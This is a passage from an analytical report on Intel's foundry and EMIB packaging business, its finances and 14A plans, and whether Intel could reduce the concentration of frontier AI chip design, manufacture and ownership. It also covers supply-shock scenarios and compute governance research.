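Packaging is where Intel is closest to being a second source for AI chips. Under the deal announced in November, Microsoft became the first company to say publicly that it would use Intel's EMIB packaging for its own Azure chips, according to Rojas. The companies did not identify the chip or give a production date. The deal also secures Microsoft a supply of Xeons for several years.

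Demand is strongest for EMIB-T, a version of EMIB whose silicon bridges have vertical connections that help deliver power to the chips and memory above. Tan told analysts in July that Intel had a growing backlog of EMIB-T orders and that customers would increase production in 2027. Vinh puts EMIB-T's yield at 98%, but says only 60–70% of the substrates it needs are usable. A shortage of usable substrates could limit Intel's packaging sales even if its own part of the process works almost perfectly.

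Intel can package chips that TSMC makes. Microsoft's Maia 200 accelerator, for example, uses TSMC's 3-nanometer process. If Microsoft moved the packaging of a chip like that to Intel, it would no longer have to compete for TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, which has often limited the supply of AI chips. But it would still need TSMC to make every wafer, and a blockade of Taiwan would still stop production.

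Intel's packaging could also make TSMC's Arizona plants more useful. TSMC has had to send wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for advanced packaging, so even chips made in Arizona have depended on Taiwan. A customer that designed its package for EMIB could instead buy wafers from TSMC in Arizona and have Intel do the advanced packaging in New Mexico, where it already does such work. This would be easier than moving the chip to Intel's 18A or 14A process.

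### Who pays for it

Intel had $293 million of revenue from outside foundry, assembly and test customers in the second quarter of 2026, up from $22 million a year earlier, according to its quarterly filing as quoted by LaPedus. Part of the increase is an accounting effect, because orders from Altera, Intel's programmable-chip business, have counted as external revenue since Intel sold a majority of it in September 2025. The figure also combines manufacturing with packaging, so it does not show how many leading-edge wafers Intel sells to others.

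The foundry's losses are much larger than its outside sales, but they are shrinking. Its operating loss fell from $2.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $2.1 billion in the second. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a loss of $1.9 billion in the third. Losses since the start of 2024 total about $30 billion. They have shrunk mostly because Intel is making its own chips more cheaply, and Hsiao describes the work on external customer programs as unfinished.

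Because of these losses, Intel warned in July 2025 that 14A and later nodes might not be worth the cost without a significant outside customer, in a statement quoted by TechSpot. The warning made these nodes riskier for customers, who could spend two years designing for a process that might never reach production. That autumn, Tan promised to add capacity only for "committed external demand", Manufacturing Dive reported.

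Intel has since become much more willing to spend. In the second quarter of 2026 it decided to commit fully to high-volume 14A production in 2028. Tan cited progress with outside customers and higher demand for Intel's own products, and the evidence for higher demand is stronger. Demand for server CPUs has made Intel a more credible foundry, because Intel itself is now a large user for 14A even if no outside customer arrives. That reliance on Intel's own products also means a slump in Xeon sales could bring back the old doubts.

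Intel no longer has an immediate shortage of money. It had about $30 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and then completed a $23 billion share sale. Shilov (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*, that some customers were considering investments in Intel or prepayments to secure future capacity, although Intel says it does not need to raise money. A large prepayment would be better evidence of commitment than another unnamed customer, because the customer would lose money by walking away.

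### The arguments for and against Intel

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in August 2025 that the US government's stake in Intel was worthwhile mainly as an implicit promise that Intel would stay in manufacturing. Customers had good reason to fear that it would leave, and Intel could not reassure them with its own promise. Intel's decision to go ahead with 14A fits this argument, though demand for Xeon explains it at least as well.

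Piper Sandler's case for Intel is that TSMC's capacity is sold out through 2028, so some designers may have to choose between Intel and a long wait. It also says Intel needs to sign a major customer by early 2027 to be ready for the 2028 ramp. But the shortage helps Intel only if Intel has capacity to sell, and in 2026 it was short of capacity too.

Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the government's stake in Intel, arguing that politics would increasingly drive the company's decisions. Politics could also drive its customers' decisions. A company that wanted to please Washington could have Intel make a minor chip and leave everything important at TSMC. Intel would still gain, since any volume helps it improve its yields and learn to serve outside customers. But such an order would do little to protect the supply of AI accelerators.

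Intel also competes with many of the companies it hopes to serve. AMD would have to trust its main rival in server CPUs with its product plans and production schedule. TSMC sells no chips of its own and has used this as a selling point since the 1980s. Intel has separated the foundry's accounts from those of its product groups, and contracts can reserve capacity, but neither removes the conflict when the product groups and an outside customer want the same wafers. Apple and Microsoft mostly design chips for their own devices and data centers, so they have less to fear and are more plausible early customers than AMD.

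### Samsung and TSMC Arizona as alternatives

Samsung is the only other company that offers leading-edge manufacturing to outside customers, and unlike Intel, it has a large, public contract for an AI chip. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to pay it $16.5 billion over several years, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, would make Tesla's AI6 chip. Samsung has also served outside customers for much longer than Intel has. Its weakness is yield, if Vinh's estimate of 50–60% is right. The research firm TrendForce put Samsung's share of the foundry market at only about 7% in 2025, against about 70% for TSMC. Samsung offers protection from a crisis over Taiwan, but it is a South Korean company that develops its processes in South Korea, so neither its ownership nor its technology is Western.

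TSMC's Arizona plants are Nvidia's easiest protection against trouble in Taiwan. They use processes for which Nvidia has already designed its chips, so it can move production there without redesigning them. However, Arizona cannot make chips on TSMC's newest nodes until the third plant opens. The plants also don't help a customer that wants more bargaining power with TSMC or fears a failure of the company itself. Intel and Samsung can help with those problems, but only if customers start designing chips for their processes years in advance.

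## Does Intel affect how concentrated frontier AI compute is?

Intel has almost no effect today on how concentrated frontier AI compute is. *Frontier AI compute* is the computing capacity that trains and runs the most capable AI models. It depends on the few companies that design, manufacture or own the accelerators, and Intel's part in all three activities is tiny. From about 2028, Intel could make manufacturing less concentrated, but that alone would not reduce Nvidia's share of design or change who owns the chips.

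### Who designs, makes and owns the chips

Nvidia designed about two thirds of the AI computing power shipped in late 2025, and Google about a fifth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, equal to 2 million H100s and double the computing power of the quarter before. The whole market is also growing, so Google's share has probably changed less than its shipments have. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales would have risen from 4.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to about 9 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Google's share would still be about 22%.

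AI developers have more alternatives to Nvidia than they used to. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs, that Oracle will rent them out, and that Anthropic has tied about $400 billion of its compute commitments to them. Amazon had probably deployed 2 to 3 million Trainium2 accelerators by the end of 2025, each about two thirds as powerful as an H100 (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Anthropic was by far the largest user of Trainium2. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first custom accelerator (CRN, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

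TSMC makes nearly all of these chips. It manufactures the main accelerators of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which made up 97% of the shipments Epoch AI counted in late 2025. Huawei designed the rest, and it too relied on TSMC for processor chips until the US tightened its export controls. TSMC has a smaller share of contract chipmaking overall. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned 75% of the revenue of *pure-play* foundries, which only make chips for others, according to Counterpoint figures in Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026).

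Ownership is more spread out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 25% of the total, mostly in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

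OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with the main chips each developer uses and who owns them.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main accelerators | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Nvidia GPUs | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
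| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google TPUs | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Nvidia GPUs | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | Nvidia GPUs | SpaceX |

The order is uncertain, since DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. None of the five developers depends on Intel's accelerators. Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a main estimate of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide, so the five had a little under 40% of the total. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and many other workloads.

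### Measuring concentration

The *Herfindahl index* is the sum of the squared market shares of all the companies in a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has an index of 1, and ten equal-sized companies have an index of 0.1. Squaring market shares gives large companies much more weight than small ones. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies called a market highly concentrated if its index was above 0.18.

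| Stage | Largest company | Its share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | 66% of shipments, late 2025 | 0.48 |
| Manufacture | TSMC | 97% of the same shipments | 0.94 |
| Ownership | Google | 25% of all chips, end of 2025 | about 0.12 |

These are rough calculations from Epoch AI's estimates. The manufacturing figure assumes that a single Chinese foundry made all of Huawei's chips, and the ownership figure assumes that the four other large American owners have equal shares.

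Suppose Intel had 0.5% of accelerator shipments and left the market. The index for design would rise from 0.477 to 0.482 if its customers spread their orders over the other designers in proportion to size, or to 0.484 if they all went to Nvidia. Intel's actual share is unknown, but its late 2024 forecast suggests an upper limit. Intel expected to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. That would have been at most 2.5% of the more than 10 million H100-equivalents sold that year. Epoch AI doubts that Intel met the forecast, because Intel wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025.

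If TSMC made every leading-edge AI wafer and its customers moved a tenth of them to Intel, the index for manufacture would fall from 1.00 to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Intel's planned 14A factory, at 20,000 wafers a month, would be big enough. A tenth of Nvidia's volume in late 2025 would have needed only about 3,000 wafers a month. A tenth of the whole market will be much more than that by 2028, but it could still fit.

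However, the indices for design and ownership would not change if Intel manufactured Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia would still set the price and decide who gets them first, developers would still write software for CUDA, and Microsoft or Meta would still buy them.

### Nvidia's supply commitments

Intel could reduce Nvidia's share of chip design indirectly, by giving Nvidia's rivals capacity they cannot get from TSMC. Nvidia has reserved supplies on a scale that few of them can match. Its supply commitments had reached $390 billion by November 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That is almost six times Intel's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Memory commitments alone stood at $160 billion in August, according to *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (Tom's Hardware).

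If Nvidia outbids another chip designer for capacity at TSMC, that designer could have Intel make its next chip, but it would still need memory and substrates. A substrate shortage already limits Intel's EMIB packaging, and Nvidia has new agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrate capacity. Nvidia could also reserve Intel's factory capacity for itself, which would make chip manufacturing less concentrated but might make chip design more concentrated.

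### If Intel stopped supplying for a year

Intel can be seen as marginal because frontier developers do not use its accelerators. But it may matter because server CPUs and packaging are both scarce, and because it might reduce dependence on Taiwan. Imagining a year without Intel is a good test of how much its CPUs and packaging matter.

Existing Xeons would keep working, and no frontier developer would lose an accelerator it had planned to train on. But the shortage of new CPUs would be severe. Based on Jon Peddie Research's figures, Intel shipped about 5.4 million server CPUs in the third quarter of 2026 and AMD about 2.8 million. AMD would have to triple its output to replace Intel, which it could not do in a year.

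AI companies would probably still get most of the CPUs they needed. The 9 million H100-equivalents sold in that quarter are perhaps 4 million accelerators, if the average one was about as powerful as a Blackwell GPU. At one CPU for every two to four accelerators, those would need 1 to 2 million CPUs, some of which Nvidia, Google and Amazon design themselves. AI companies could also outbid almost anyone else, so ordinary companies replacing old servers would go without. Eight Blackwell GPUs cost roughly $280,000, while the two Xeons in the same server have a list price of about $10,000 each. Paying double for the CPUs would add about $20,000, or only about 7% of the cost of the GPUs.

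Agents are the main reason to doubt this. If agents need one CPU per accelerator, demand would rise to about 4 million CPUs a quarter, more than AMD makes. Developers also use CPUs in training to run the programs and tests a model learns from. A year without Intel could therefore slow the spread of agents and some kinds of training, though it would not stop frontier AI.

Losing Intel's packaging would hardly matter in 2026, since customers for EMIB-T do not plan to increase production until 2027, but it could matter a great deal by 2028. If TSMC makes a chip and only Intel can package it, a failure at either company stops production. Packaging at Intel therefore makes the supply of AI chips more secure only if the customer can also have them packaged elsewhere.

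### If TSMC's plants in Taiwan stopped for a year

A shutdown of the plants would be far worse. If they closed at the end of 2026, and sales kept to Epoch AI's growth rate until then, the world would have a little over 50 million H100-equivalents at that point. Without the shutdown, it would add about 80 million more in 2027. If the plants stayed shut all that year, most of that growth would disappear, leaving only what companies could build from stockpiles and from chips made elsewhere.

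TSMC's Arizona plants would lack packaging from Taiwan, and Intel could help only with chips already designed for its packaging or its factories. Intel could keep making Xeon CPUs if it still got substrates. That would be useful because AMD's EPYC CPUs also depend on TSMC, but more CPUs would not replace the missing accelerators.

Intel would be much more valuable in a shutdown of TSMC's Taiwan plants if customers had already moved a tenth of their AI wafers to it. They could not do that by 2027, but the same numbers can be used to estimate the benefit in a later year. Intel's tenth would supply about 8 million H100-equivalents, enough for the world's AI computing power to grow by about 15% that year instead of hardly at all. The Herfindahl index does not measure this benefit. Intel might be making most of the world's new AI chips during the shutdown, so the index for manufacturing could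 be as high as before.

A chip shortage would make concentrated ownership matter more. Frontier models would keep running on existing chips, and their developers could even expand for a while by outbidding other users, since the five largest developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on the companies that rent them computing power, and Google, which competes with both, owns more AI chips than anyone else.

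Bradley Martin and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, used a tabletop exercise to study the loss of Taiwan's chips and found no good short-term options for the United States (*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, 2023). This finding supports building alternatives early, though the study was about advanced chips in general, not Intel's suitability as the alternative.

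### Chokepoints and regulation

Few researchers who study AI compute and its governance have written much about Intel. Epoch AI covers Intel's accelerators in a single paragraph. Researchers have written far more about *chokepoints*, the stages of the supply chain that a few companies control, so most conclusions about Intel have to be inferred from that work.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued for using chokepoints. Governments can count chips and withhold them, which they cannot easily do with data or algorithms, and they have only a few suppliers to deal with. A government that wants to know who is building a very large AI system can ask a handful of chip designers and cloud companies for their records.

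US export controls on AI chips work this way, and China's share of just over 5% is some evidence that they have had an effect. Smuggling weakens the controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who works at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024. Epoch AI considers smuggling on this scale significant, but closing much of the gap with American companies would, in its view, take millions of chips.

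Some proposals would put the controls inside the chip. In a 2024 RAND paper, Gabriel Kulp, Heim and colleagues examined chips that need a renewable license to run at full speed, or that can connect only to a fixed group of other chips. The designer would have to build in these features, so moving production of an Nvidia GPU from TSMC to Intel would not remove them. A second manufacturer would give regulators one more company to supervise, which is a small burden.

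Other researchers see the same concentration as a danger. In *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued that scarce, concentrated compute strengthens the largest technology companies, and favored competition policy as a remedy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues also warned that badly designed controls on compute could centralize power.

Intel would do little to reduce the danger that worries Vipra and Myers West, because Nvidia would still design most of the chips and the same cloud companies would own them. It could do more to limit the disruption to chip supply from a war or an earthquake in Taiwan. But it would bring more of the world's chipmaking under the control of the US government, which already regulates exports of AI chips and owns more than 8% of Intel. If the main concern is one government having too much power over AI, a successful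 Intel could make things worse.
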